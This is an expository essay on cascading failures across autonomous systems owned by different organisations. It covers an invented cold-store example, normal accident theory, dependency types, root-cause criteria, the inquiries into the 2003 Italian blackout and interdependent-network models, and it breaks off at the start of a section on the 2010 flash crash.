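# Cascading failures across autonomous systems with different owners, and why their root causes are hard to find

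## Coupled systems, separate owners and the idea of a root cause

In a cascading failure, the failure of one part causes others to fail in turn. Power grids, stock markets and computer networks have all had cascading failures. Autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each step, now do much of the work in all three. For example, protective relays open circuits, trading programs sell assets, and cloud software redirects traffic. AI agents are a recent type of autonomous system. They are language models in a software loop that plans, acts through tools and observes the results.

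The systems in a cascade often have different owners. An owner is the organisation that controls a system, can change it and holds its records. When a failure spreads from one owner's system to another's, people want to know its root cause. This is the factor an inquiry names as the origin, usually because removing it would have prevented the failure. People often cannot agree on a root cause, partly because no owner has all the records. Some disagreement would remain even with complete evidence, because the idea of a root cause is less precise than it seems.

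### Three companies and a cold store

Three invented companies serve as an example. Alder sells a feed of the wholesale electricity price, updated every five minutes. If Alder loses its connection to the market, its software repeats the last price and flags it as old. Birch manages refrigeration for other firms. Its program switches their compressors off when Alder's price rises above a threshold and on again when the price falls. If no price arrives, it runs the compressors. Cedar, a customer of Birch, keeps chilled food for sixty shops in a warehouse with two cold rooms. If either room stays above 8°C for half an hour, Cedar's program withdraws all the stock and cancels the morning's deliveries.

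At 01:55 one Tuesday, a power station drops off the grid, the price jumps to ten times its usual level, and Birch's program switches Cedar's compressors off. At 02:00 Alder takes its market connection down for three hours of weekly maintenance, and the feed starts to repeat the 01:55 price with the flag set. The true price is back to normal by 02:05. Birch's program does not read the flag, which Alder added two years after Birch wrote the program, so the compressors stay off. By 04:00 one of Cedar's rooms has passed 8°C. At 04:30 Cedar's program cancels all sixty deliveries.

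Every program followed its specification, so an engineer could call all three reliable. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that reliability and safety must be kept distinct for this reason. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Their real example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, which was normal and expected. The software followed its requirements in treating these signals as touchdown, and it shut the engines down too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, software and engines all worked.

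So "failing", in the definition of a cascading failure, has to mean that a part stops delivering what another part needs, whether or not anything inside it has malfunctioned. *Controlling Cascading Failure* likewise says that an outage in one infrastructure can leave others unable to provide their normal service "through no malfunction of their own". A dependency is a relation in which one system needs another's output or service to keep working. Birch depends on Alder's prices, and Cedar depends on Birch's switching.

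The trigger is the event that starts a particular failure, as distinct from the conditions that let it spread. Here it is the disconnection at 02:00, which froze a high price in the feed. The price jump five minutes earlier could also be called the trigger, and real inquiries have similar disputes. A contributing factor is a condition without which the failure would not have happened or would have been smaller. The unread flag is one, although it had been there for two years and done no harm. The sociologist Barry Turner built a theory of disasters on this difference in the 1970s. *Barry Turner*, a study of his work, reproduces a passage describing an "incubation stage" in which such features accumulate unnoticed until a precipitating event. Turner meant his sequence to cover failures of foresight between organisations as well as inside them.

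Suppose instead that a flood had cut the power to Alder's servers, Birch's control room and Cedar's warehouse within the same ten minutes. The shops would lose the same deliveries, but this would be a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail because of one shared condition and none brings down another. A better flag on the price feed would help against an old price but not against a flood, which calls for a remedy such as moving the warehouse uphill. One event can also contain both patterns. If Birch controls forty warehouses, the old price reaches each of them through Birch, which is a cascade. The warehouses have no links to one another, so an investigator who looked only at them would correctly describe a common-cause failure.

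According to *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems* (Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, 2018), power engineers use "cascading failure" for dependent failures of single components that weaken a grid step by step, while writers on infrastructure use it more narrowly, for a disruption that spreads from one infrastructure to another. The definition at the start of this section covers both.

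### Complexity, coupling and the accidents nobody can foresee

The best-known account of why sound parts can combine badly is *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* that the book grew out of a 1979 request for a position paper on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where much of the reactor core melted.

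Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. Interactive complexity is the extent to which a component can affect others outside the normal production sequence, whether or not anyone designed it to. Tight coupling means there is no "slack or buffer or give between two items", a phrase *When accidents are normal* quotes from the book. In practice, a tightly coupled connection has so little slack or delay that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene.

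Perrow argued that some parts of any large system will fail, because of design mistakes, operator errors, faulty supplies, poor procedures or a harsh environment. In an interactively complex system, two or more of these small failures will sometimes combine in a way that no designer expected and no operator can make sense of at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failure spreads before anyone understands it. Both conditions matter. Perrow counted universities as complex systems, and they do have strange interactions, but a week's delay seldom hurts anybody. A simple, tightly coupled process can fail quickly, but its designers can list the possible failures in advance and build a safeguard against each.

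Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from a property of the system, though he thought they were rare. The theory predicts that one will happen sooner or later, but nobody can foresee which small failures will combine to cause it. On the night of the cancelled deliveries, the brief price jump and the weekly maintenance slot were both unremarkable, and only a repeated figure and an unread flag connected them.

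Perrow argued that extra safety equipment does not easily solve the problem, because each device adds parts that can interact. Leveson and colleagues agree on this point and cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose booster rockets had a backup for each rubber sealing ring. The failure of the main ring led to the failure of its backup, and confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in the cold. Perrow preferred modules that can fail without causing their neighbours to fail, and he wanted society to abandon systems, including existing nuclear plants, that could cause a catastrophe and cannot be divided into such modules.

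Other researchers started from the observation that some organisations do hazardous work for decades with very few accidents. The organisational theorist Karl Weick recalled, in a piece reprinted in *Organizing for Reliability*, that Perrow's proposal "encouraged counterpoint", which became known as research on high-reliability organisations. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and the management of power grids. They credited the good records to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, backup in people as well as equipment, and a readiness to let those closest to the work decide. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

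This reply is a good argument against the claim that accidents are inevitable however hard people try, but it applies poorly to a chain of companies. Calling off a landing at sea is almost always safe because there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, as Leveson and colleagues point out, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and neither the pilot nor any one controller had the information to prevent it. Nobody can be sure that a local action is safe unless somebody knows the state of the whole system. The organisations in these studies also had well-understood, slow-changing technology and, in peacetime, few goals that competed with safety, and each carrier had one chain of command. Even if Alder, Birch and Cedar each had an excellent safety culture, they could still lose the food.

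A more damaging objection to both camps is that they tend to judge a system's complexity and coupling after they know whether it has had accidents. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the quadrant of his chart that is high on both dimensions, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying has a remarkably low accident rate. He put manufacturing low on the chart, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he conceded that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, and that he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing the scheme on fresh cases. If a system is called tightly coupled because it had an accident, tight coupling cannot explain that accident. His critics made the same mistake when they described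 air traffic control as tightly coupled but safe. Its designers had deliberately loosened the coupling with separate sectors, limited handovers and wide spacing between aircraft, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

The cold store shows how the circularity creeps in. The link from Alder to Birch is tight by any standard: a price arrives and the compressors respond within seconds. The link from Birch to Cedar has two hours of slack in it, because a cold room warms slowly. Had Cedar employed a night watchman with a thermometer, the food would have survived and nobody would have thought the arrangement tightly coupled. After the loss, it is tempting to apply the label to the entire chain. (Psychologists study a general form of this temptation under the name of hindsight bias.)

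It is also unclear how many accidents the theory covers. In his 2012 essay, Perrow defines a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" but unexpected interactions still cause a cascade. He therefore excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, because the people in charge had not played safe. Three Mile Island may not meet the definition either. In a later summary of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow grants that people throughout the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he argues that trying harder would not have been enough. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins concludes that the theory applies to a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too loosely defined to show where the category ends, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

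A narrower but still useful point survives this criticism. Complexity and coupling are properties of particular designs and links, and an engineer can assess them before anything goes wrong. Leveson and colleagues conclude, optimistically, that accidents are not normal in any industry as such, because engineers usually control how much complexity and coupling they put into a system. That holds where somebody designs the whole system, but nobody designed the chain from Alder to Cedar. The chain is much more like the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, which Leveson and colleagues also discuss, taking their account from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Separate people decided on the ship's design, the harbour's design, the handling of cargo and passengers, the timetable and the running of the vessel. Each decision could be correct within its own limits, but none of these people knew how theirs would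 interact with the rest.

### Four kinds of dependency

To find the links in such a chain before it fails, an analyst needs to know what kinds of link to look for. According to Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, the classification most widely used in American homeland security comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). That paper covers infrastructures such as power, water, rail and telecommunications, and was written after events like the 1998 loss of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite. It distinguishes a dependency, in which the state of one infrastructure influences another, from an interdependency, in which each influences the other. Excerpts reprinted by Penn State World Campus for a course on health care planning give the paper's four kinds of link,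 with examples.

Two infrastructures are physically interdependent if each needs the other's material output, as when a railway carries coal to a power station that supplies the railway with electricity. A cyber interdependency means that an infrastructure's state depends on information sent through an information network, as when computers control a grid or direct railcars. Infrastructures are geographically interdependent if one local event can change the state of all of them. For example, a power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge have no effect on each other in normal use, but an explosion can cut both. Any other interdependency is called logical. For example, cheap petrol can cause congestion because more people decide to drive on holiday.

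These kinds overlap, as the paper that defines them acknowledges. Geographic dependency is hardly a dependency in the ordinary sense, since neither system needs the other, but their shared location exposes both to common-cause failure. Logical dependency is defined mainly by exclusion, although Lewis and Petit also tie it to decisions about people and money. It may matter more for automated systems than the petrol example suggests. If Birch's program restarts forty warehouses at the same moment, the extra demand can raise the price, and a rival's program that has never exchanged data with Birch's will switch its own customers off in response.

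In the cold store, the links from Alder to Birch and from Birch to Cedar are cyber dependencies, and Cedar's need for electricity is a physical dependency. Cedar also depends on Alder indirectly, through Birch, which Lewis and Petit call a second-order dependency. A hospital that checks whether its electricity company is sound has checked a first-order dependency, but its second-order dependency on the gas pipeline that feeds the power station is much easier to miss.

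The framework has five dimensions besides the type of link. *Critical Infrastructure Dependencies*, by Phillips et al., includes a table adapted from the framework that lists coupling, which can be loose or tight as in Perrow's work, and three types of failure. Two are the cascading and common-cause failures already described. The third is an escalating failure, in which trouble in one system worsens a separate, independent failure in another. An example would be a driver shortage that happened to delay Cedar's replacement stock on the same morning.

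### The counterfactual test

A map of dependencies shows the routes a failure could take. To explain a failure that has already happened, people usually apply a counterfactual test, often without stating it. They count X as a cause if the failure would not have happened without X. For the night in question, this test gives the following results.

| Factor | Owner | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
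| Price jump at 01:55 | None of the three | The feed repeats an ordinary price and the compressors run all night |
| Maintenance at 02:00 | Alder | The true price arrives by 02:05 and the compressors restart |
| Rule of repeating the last price | Alder | No price arrives, so Birch's program runs the compressors |
| Program that ignores the flag | Birch | The program treats an old price as no price and runs the compressors |
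| No limit on time switched off | Birch | With a limit of one hour in any three, the room never reaches 8°C |
| No thermostat that can overrule Birch | Cedar | The compressors restart at 7°C |
| Rule that treats both rooms as one | Cedar | Thirty shops lose their deliveries instead of sixty |

Six factors pass the test. Removing the seventh would only have halved the damage, which still makes it a contributing factor. Every company has at least one of the six, and the list could be longer, since the shops would also have had their food if Cedar had never hired Birch or if the price of electricity had been fixed. The test can rule out irrelevant events, such as a technician at Birch replacing an office printer that evening, but it can't be expected to narrow the list to one factor.

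Another weakness of the test is that its result depends on what replaces the factor being removed. Without Alder's rule of repeating the last price, the feed might send nothing, and the food would survive. But Alder might instead have chosen to send the highest price of the past hour, a cautious figure for customers who buy power, and the food would still spoil. The test can also fail to identify any cause. If a fuse in Cedar's compressors had blown at 02:10, correcting the price alone would not have saved the food, and neither would replacing the fuse alone. Each fault would therefore fail the test, although together they plainly account for the loss. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the usual remedy is to test faults in combination as well as singly. Finally, the outcomes in the right-hand column are assumed because the case is invented. In a real case, somebody has to work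 them out by simulation or judgement, for equipment that may belong to several firms.

Even if everyone accepted the table, an inquiry would still need a criterion for choosing one of the six factors as the root cause, and the obvious criteria lead to different choices.

The most natural criterion is which event came first, and that night it was the price jump. But Birch wrote a program with no time limit years earlier, so the answer depends on how far back the inquiry starts. Looking for the abnormal event also favours the price jump, since the maintenance was weekly and all the rules were standing ones. But none of the three companies can prevent price jumps, so an inquiry that cares about prevention may instead look for whatever is cheapest to fix. That might be Birch's missing time limit, which is a few lines of code, or Cedar's thermostat, depending on whose costs the inquiry counts.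 An inquiry may also look for a breach of a rule. So far there is none, but if Alder's terms of service required customers to check the flag, Birch would be in breach, and if a food-safety regulation required an independent thermostat, Cedar would be. Under this criterion, the root cause can move from one company to another depending on the contracts and regulations, even though the physical events are the same.

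None of these criteria is unreasonable. An engineer who wants to avoid a repeat has good reason to prefer the cheapest fix, and a court deciding who should pay has good reason to ask about breaches. The confusion comes from presenting the choice of a root cause as a finding of fact. "The root cause was Birch's software" combines a factual claim, that the deliveries would have gone out had the software been different, with a preference for Birch's factor over five others that passed the same test. Evidence can settle the claim but not the preference, so two competent inquiries can agree on every event of the night and still name different root causes.

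### What separate ownership adds

All of this would be true even if one firm owned the feed, the controls and the warehouse. Separate ownership makes finding the root cause harder in four more ways.

Failure attribution means identifying which component, and which of its actions, led to a failure. It requires a trace, the ordered record of what each component received, did and passed on, but here the trace is split among three systems. Cedar's part goes back only to a command from Birch, and Birch's goes back only to a price from Alder, so all three parts must be joined in one sequence.

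People are unaware of some of their dependencies. Cedar, for example, may never have heard of Alder. *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems*, a paper on the website of Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, warns that operators make decisions with limited information about the state of one another's systems.

Each company benefits if the root cause is attributed to another company, and each decides which of its own records to hand over.

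Often, no one has the authority to order all the owners to produce their records or change their systems. For example, when failures in a Texas winter storm spread from gas-fired generation to the wider power grid, the water supply and the petrochemical industry, "no single system operator was responsible", according to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*.

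## The Italian blackout of 2003: three inquiries and a mathematical model

In the early hours of Sunday 28 September 2003, a tree in Switzerland caused a short circuit on a power line. Less than half an hour later, almost all of Italy had lost power. The blackout affected more than 56 million people and trapped 30,000 on trains, according to Johnson's *Analysing the Causes of the Italian and Swiss Blackout, 28th September 2003*. Sicily did not have all its power back until 21:40. Three inquiries later agreed on most of what had happened but named different causes.

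### From a tree to a national blackout

Most of continental Europe's generators run in step at 50 Hz (cycles per second) on one connected grid with many owners. When a line disconnects, the power it carried shifts immediately to the remaining routes. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power station. After such a loss, they must restore the grid's ability to survive another as soon as possible.

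The fullest chronology is in UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). UCTE, the Union for the Coordination of Transmission of Electricity, was the association of continental Europe's grid operators. Its committee warned that some of the listed times might be inaccurate because the protective devices did not share a clock. For the crucial seconds, it could use satellite-synchronised recorders in other countries, which showed the loss of each Swiss line as a small step in frequency.

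At 03:00 Italy was importing 6,951 megawatts (MW), about a quarter of the power it was using. Pumps lifting water into reservoirs for daytime electricity generation were using 3,487 MW.

The Lukmanier line, which crosses the Swiss Alps, was carrying about 86% of its maximum current. Its conductor heated, expanded and sagged until current jumped to a tree. (*After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003*, an early UCTE statement, reported that a tree had fallen on the line.) Automatic equipment tried twice to reconnect the line, then disconnected it for good at 03:01:42. Much of its load moved to the nearby San Bernardino line, which then ran at about 110% of its rating. UCTE's experts later calculated that the San Bernardino line could carry this load for about 15 minutes before sagging below its design clearance.

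The Swiss operators first tried to reconnect the Lukmanier line. At 03:08:23 a safety device blocked the attempt because the phase difference between the voltages at the line's two ends was 42 degrees, above the device's limit of 30. While a line is open, this difference grows as more power flows around it by other routes. Closing the line when the difference is large gives nearby generators a damaging jolt.

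At 03:10:47 ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, telephoned GRTN, the Italian grid operator, and asked it to cut imports by 300 MW. GRTN did so within ten minutes. But the cut reduced flows across all of Italy's borders, so only a small part of it relieved the San Bernardino line. Two adjustments to Swiss transformers, at 03:18 and 03:22, also had little effect.

The San Bernardino line touched a tree and disconnected at 03:25:21. A smaller Swiss line disconnected four seconds later. Italy's generators then fell out of step with the rest of Europe's, and protective relays opened the remaining links, as designed. About 12 seconds after the loss of the San Bernardino line, Italy was isolated except for a weak connection through Slovenia, which lasted another minute.

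Relays in Italy's automatic defences switched off the pumps and then blocks of customers, removing 10,900 MW of demand, far more than the lost imports. But the voltage in northern Italy had collapsed during the separation, and Italian power stations were disconnecting too. Two and a half minutes after the separation, with about 7,500 MW of generation lost, the frequency reached 47.5 Hz, the level at which the system could no longer keep running. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) also discusses faults in the way the automatic defences operated.

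Separation did not make a blackout inevitable. In May 1993, most of the Italian grid had also separated, with a shortfall of 4,100 MW, and the same kind of defences had stabilised its frequency at 48.8 Hz.

### What each operator could see and order

ETRANS did not own a grid. It coordinated seven Swiss companies, among them ATEL and EGL, which operated the two lines that failed.

| Operator | Could see | Could order |
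|---|---|---|
| ETRANS | The Swiss grid as a whole, using the companies' data | Coordinated action by the Swiss companies; help from abroad only by request |
| ATEL and EGL | Their own lines and transformers | Switching on their own grids |
| GRTN | The Italian grid, and a limited feed of flows on the main Swiss lines | Italian generation, and a stop to the pumps within about five minutes |
| RTE (France) | The French grid, including changes caused by events abroad | French generation and switching |

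Even the first row is open to dispute. UCTE accepted a formal assurance that ETRANS's operators had the powers they needed. But the Italian and French energy regulators, AEEG and CRE, note in their joint *Report on the events of September 28th, 2003* (2004) that ETRANS had no direct control over how ATEL and EGL switched their grids.

The most effective remedy was in Italy. Under ETRANS's checklist for losing the Lukmanier line, the operator was to inform GRTN and ask it to stop the pumps and raise generation. Stopping the pumps would have cut demand by nearly twelve times the 300 MW that ETRANS actually requested. If ETRANS had asked for this in the same call, the pumps could have been off by about 03:16, roughly a minute before the 15-minute limit expired. But ETRANS had one operator on shift, and the operators did not know of the limit.

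Nobody has established exactly what was said in the call. GRTN said it had heard only a request to reduce imports, while ETRANS said it had also told GRTN about both the lost line and the overloaded one. ETRANS's log supports this, but neither side gave the committee a recording. The checklist also required a confirming fax. ETRANS's fax journal lists the first one at 04:34, an hour after the blackout, and GRTN said that none arrived before 09:41.

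UCTE's experts thought GRTN had no duty to act unprompted, since the Swiss lines lay outside its area of responsibility. GRTN had noticed that flows were fluctuating, but they broke no limit on the Italian grid. RTE also noticed the fluctuations, and found that the new flows would overload a French line if another line failed. At 03:02 it ordered two power stations to produce more, although ETRANS had not called it. GRTN and RTE were each applying the same test to their own grid, and neither owned the line in danger.

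### Three inquiries and their causes

The Swiss Federal Office of Energy and the two regulators announced in a joint press release of 6 October, *Blackout* (2003), that they would investigate together. The arrangement broke down before the end of autumn. According to AEEG and CRE, the Swiss office supplied no information and wanted the grid companies to take part, which the regulators thought incompatible with the inquiry's independence. The Swiss office replied in *Blackout in Italy* (2003) that it had passed on everything it could without breaching data protection or revealing business secrets. In December the Swiss electricity companies also refused to send the regulators any data, saying that other inquiries already had it.

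The regulators investigated a failure on the Swiss grid using Swiss data that UCTE and the Swiss office had published. The Swiss office had also drawn on UCTE's interim report. The inquiries' agreement on the sequence of events is weaker confirmation than it looks, because much of it is based on the same records.

UCTE named four root causes. It called two decisive: the failure to reconnect the Lukmanier line, and the operators' lack of urgency about the San Bernardino line, including the inadequate request to Italy. The third was the instability that ended Italy's attempt to run alone. UCTE said this instability had not started the event. The fourth, rated only as possible, was insufficient tree cutting.

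The regulators, AEEG and CRE, blamed the Swiss companies. They said the companies had prepared badly, had broken UCTE's rules before the first line failed, and had then made operational mistakes that directly caused the loss of the second line. They thought that neither the growth nor the variability of cross-border trade had caused the separation.

The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations throughout Europe* (2003) took almost the opposite view, calling the reasons UCTE gave "merely the trigger". It said the underlying cause was an unresolved conflict between trading interests and the requirements for running the network safely. It also said that Italy had responded too slowly to the telephone call, though AEEG and CRE put GRTN's cut at 425 MW, well above the 300 MW that ETRANS had asked for.

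Much of the argument came down to two technical questions.

The inquiries disagreed about whether the grid had met the N-1 rule at 03:00. UCTE concluded that it had, because stopping the Italian pumps would have dealt with the loss of the Lukmanier line. GRTN had stopped pumps on request before, although no formal agreement obliged it to. AEEG and CRE pointed to the text of the rule, which allows an operator to count on a neighbour's help only by prior agreement. If stopping the pumps is not counted, the Swiss grid was already insecure before the tree was involved. Both sides knew that stopping the pumps would have been enough and that no formal agreement existed. The first mistake was in Sunday's response if an informal practice counts under the rule, and in Saturday's planning if it does not.

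On 8 September 2000, the same two Swiss lines had failed 25 minutes apart. Italy stayed connected that night after raising its generation by 1,800 MW, and the three countries later agreed on an emergency procedure for informing one another by fax. The regulators, AEEG and CRE, also concluded from this precedent that the Swiss companies should have foreseen the danger.

The other question was whether too much power had been flowing through Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Italian blackout sparked by insufficient control* reports the Swiss office's figure of 550 MW above the agreed amount. UCTE put Italy's excess imports at no more than 300 MW. Both figures can be right, because the first covers only the flow through Switzerland and the second covers all of Italy's imports. UCTE's figures for 03:00 show 3,610 MW crossing from Switzerland to Italy against a schedule of 3,068 MW, an excess of 542 MW,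 while the flow from France was 438 MW below schedule.

AEEG and CRE replied that electricity normally behaves this way, and gave an example with three imaginary countries. A sells 2,000 MW to C, and B sells 3,000 MW to C. With the line resistances they chose, half of A's power travels through B, and a sixth of B's travels through A. The border between A and C then carries 1,500 MW and the one between B and C carries 3,500 MW, although nobody has broken a contract. The regulators argued that the fair comparison was between the actual flow and the physical flow that operators had forecast the day before. For the Swiss border, the forecast was 3,686 MW, slightly more than actually flowed.

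This is a good reply to the charge that Italy was taking power it had not arranged. It does not fully answer the Swiss complaint that trading arrangements made by others regularly sent power through Swiss lines, because those flows could place a heavy burden on the lines even if they were forecast accurately.

Swiss inspectors found that ATEL and EGL had met the maintenance regulations, but this does little to settle the cause of the tree contact. AEEG and CRE point out from the inspectors' own report that sag was calculated at 40°C under those regulations, although lines could operate at up to 80°C. The Lukmanier line was at 72°C when it touched the tree and sagged 1.6 metres more than its maximum under the design conditions. The San Bernardino line reached 103°C. A summer inspection had also found trees that needed cutting on the section where the first fault occurred, and the work was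 due to start in November.

Each cause suited the body that named it. UCTE's members wrote the rules and ran the grids. Its committee included representatives of the operators involved and experts from other operators, and it looked for causes that managers could act on. It found mistakes in operation but no fundamental deficiency in the rules. The regulators wanted the rules to be legally binding and asked to check compliance themselves. Their joint report also stopped at the moment of separation and left Italy's own collapse to a later report by AEEG. The Swiss office, from a country outside the European Union, asked for a say in how Italy and its neighbours allocated transmission capacity.

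None of this proves that anyone distorted the evidence. Johnson, who mapped the disagreement between the inquiries, treats the idea that grid companies unduly influenced UCTE's inquiry as an assumption that needs further evidence. A simpler explanation is that each body focused on what it had the power to change, or wanted the power to change. All the causes they named could pass the counterfactual test described earlier, except perhaps the tree cutting, which nobody had fully investigated.

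### A model of two networks that need each other

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared several blackouts and found that a trivial event had repeatedly combined with other conditions, such as unavailable equipment. Physicists sought a more general explanation of why small shocks can have such large effects, and Buldyrev and colleagues proposed one in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), which *Nature* published in 2010 with the Italian blackout as its illustration. In their model, power stations supply communication servers, and the servers control the power stations. If a station fails, its server fails too, which can disable other stations and then their servers. In an example in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up with the same title, the loss of one power station eventually blacks out more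 than half the system.

The mathematical model has two very large networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Links inside each network are random, with an average of k per node. Each node in A is paired with one node in B. An initial shock destroys all but a share p of the nodes in A. After that, a node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main cluster of its own network.

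Let P be the share of nodes still working when the cascade has stopped. In a random network of this kind, the chance that a node has no working neighbour is exp(−kP), so the chance that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−kP). A node in A must have survived the shock, must have a working neighbour in A, and must have a partner with a working neighbour in B. Multiplying the three probabilities gives

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

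For a single network the partner's condition disappears, and with it the square. The following results are for k = 4.

| Share surviving the shock (p) | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76% | 71% |
| 0.65 | 59% | 46% |
| 0.62 | 55% | 37% |
| 0.60 | 53% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 0% |

As p falls from 0.62 to 0.60, the share of the pair's nodes that still work drops from 37% to zero. The exact threshold comes from substituting x for kP and rearranging the equation as p = x/(k(1 − exp(−x))²). The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.455/k, at x ≈ 1.256. If p is smaller than that, the only solution is P = 0. For k = 4 the threshold is about 0.614, and just above it 31% of the nodes still work. A single network has a threshold of 1/k, or 0.25, and its working share shrinks smoothly to zero as p approaches it. *Cascading Failures in Complex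 Networks* (2020), a review, describes the same contrast between gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

The collapse can look gradual while it is happening. At p = 0.60, the first round of failures leaves 53% of A working, the second leaves 43% of B, the third leaves 39% of A, and the fourth leaves 36% of B. The losses shrink until each round removes only about one and a half percentage points, and an observer might reasonably think the worst was over. Then the losses grow again, and the fifteenth round leaves nothing working.

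*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* also shows that, in the model, a wider spread in the number of links per node makes interdependent networks more fragile. A single network with a few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, usually withstands random failures well because most failures hit unimportant nodes. In interdependent networks, however, a hub fails when its partner in the other network does, and that partner may be poorly connected.

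### How well the model fits Italy

The model has serious problems as an account of the Italian blackout, beginning with the order of events. UCTE's chronology places the trouble with voice and data communications at around 08:00, during the restoration. Later that morning, the control system could not monitor the areas around Naples and Palermo for several hours. The earlier collapse had taken two and a half minutes, and UCTE attributes the loss of power stations to electrical and mechanical causes, such as low frequency and hot exhaust gases. Communications did depend on power, and restoring power did depend on communications, but the chronology contains little sign that failing servers brought down power stations during the collapse.

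The model collapses suddenly partly because it assumes one-to-one dependency, in which every node fails when its partner in the other network fails. A server with a battery does not stop when its power station does, and Johnson describes parts of the internet failing as backup supplies ran out. A power station can usually run for some time without instructions. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin relaxed the assumption in 2010 by letting only some nodes depend on a partner, and found that the collapse becomes gradual when the share of dependent nodes is low enough. Someone therefore has to measure that share in a real system to tell whether it would collapse suddenly.

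In *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, Danziger and Barabási (2022) describe the evidence for direct failures between networks as limited, and study how the repair of one network slows down when another is not working. This slowing of repairs is much closer to what happened in Italy from 08:00 onwards.

The second problem with the model is how failure spreads. In the model, a node fails because it has lost its connections, but the San Bernardino line failed because it was still connected and had to carry the power that the Lukmanier line no longer could. Disconnection alone also doesn't easily explain how the loss of two lines led to a national blackout, since a pair of large random networks with k = 4 can lose up to 38% of the nodes in one of them before collapsing. Grids can also survive being cut off. Italy did in 1993, and in 2003 a few small areas that had become isolated kept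 their power while the main Italian grid went dark. The Swiss canton of Ticino was still connected to Italy and went dark with it.

Hines and colleagues tested the more general idea that a grid's pattern of connections reveals where it is vulnerable. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern American grid and on a standard test network. They measured the damage in three ways. Two used only the map of connections: the average distance between nodes, and the loss of connection between consumers and generators. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation of how power flows and lines overload. All three agreed that deliberate attacks do more harm than random failures, but they disagreed about which attacks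 were worst, and in individual simulations they were only mildly correlated. Hines and colleagues concluded that purely topological measures can be misleading. (Evidence that failures can skip over the wiring map altogether comes in a later section.)

Bonamassa and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid universality classes of systemic cascades*, argue that cascades in many different models fall into two classes, each with its own characteristic behaviour near the point of collapse. This makes the abrupt collapse seem less like a product of one set of assumptions, but it does not show that a particular power grid belongs to either class.

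### Does more interconnection raise the risk?

The Italian blackout showed both a danger and a benefit of connecting networks, whereas the Buldyrev model, taken at face value, is an argument for keeping them apart. Interconnection let a Swiss fault reach Sicily, but it also protected the rest of the grid. When Italy separated, the rest of the grid suddenly had about 6,400 MW too much power. Its frequency rose by roughly a quarter of a cycle per second and nearly 2,400 MW of generation disconnected or cut back, but operators restored normal conditions in about an hour. A shortfall of the same size had helped to bring down the smaller Italian system in minutes. Italy then used its links to the rest of the grid to recover, and by 08:00 it was importing 3,800 MW. Sicily tried several times to restart without the mainland and could not.

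Korkali and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, compared the Buldyrev type of model with more realistic simulations of a power grid coupled to a communication network. In the realistic simulations, the communication network lets operators see an overload and reduce demand before lines fail, and more coupling made the system less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. Buldyrev's 2010 model includes the harm from losing a connection but not the benefit of having one, so it could hardly have shown that coupling reduces risk. A better data link between ETRANS and GRTN would have added a dependency, but it might have prevented the 2003 blackout.

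*Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) instead models links that carry load. In its simulation, grains of sand fall on the nodes of two networks. A node with too many grains topples and passes them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. Adding a few links between the networks made the largest cascades in each one rarer, because each could pass some of its sand to the other, but adding many made them more common again. The extra links gave each network more ways to pass its overload to the other, and they let the whole system carry more load, which fed larger cascades.

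The best number of links is therefore in between, but when the two networks differ in capacity, their owners prefer different numbers. In 2003 Switzerland had to keep its lines safe while they carried power traded by other countries, and it wanted to help decide how much they carried. Italy and France wanted Switzerland to have an independent grid operator and a regulator with access to its records.

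## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped about 1,000 points. No economic news could explain such a sudden fall and recovery, which became known as the flash crash.

Studies of the flash crash mostly used different data, because traders, brokers and exchanges each held part of the record. The studies' conclusions depended a good deal on which part they used. The inquiries into the Italian blackout disagreed even though they used much of the same data.

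### Contracts, order books and market makers

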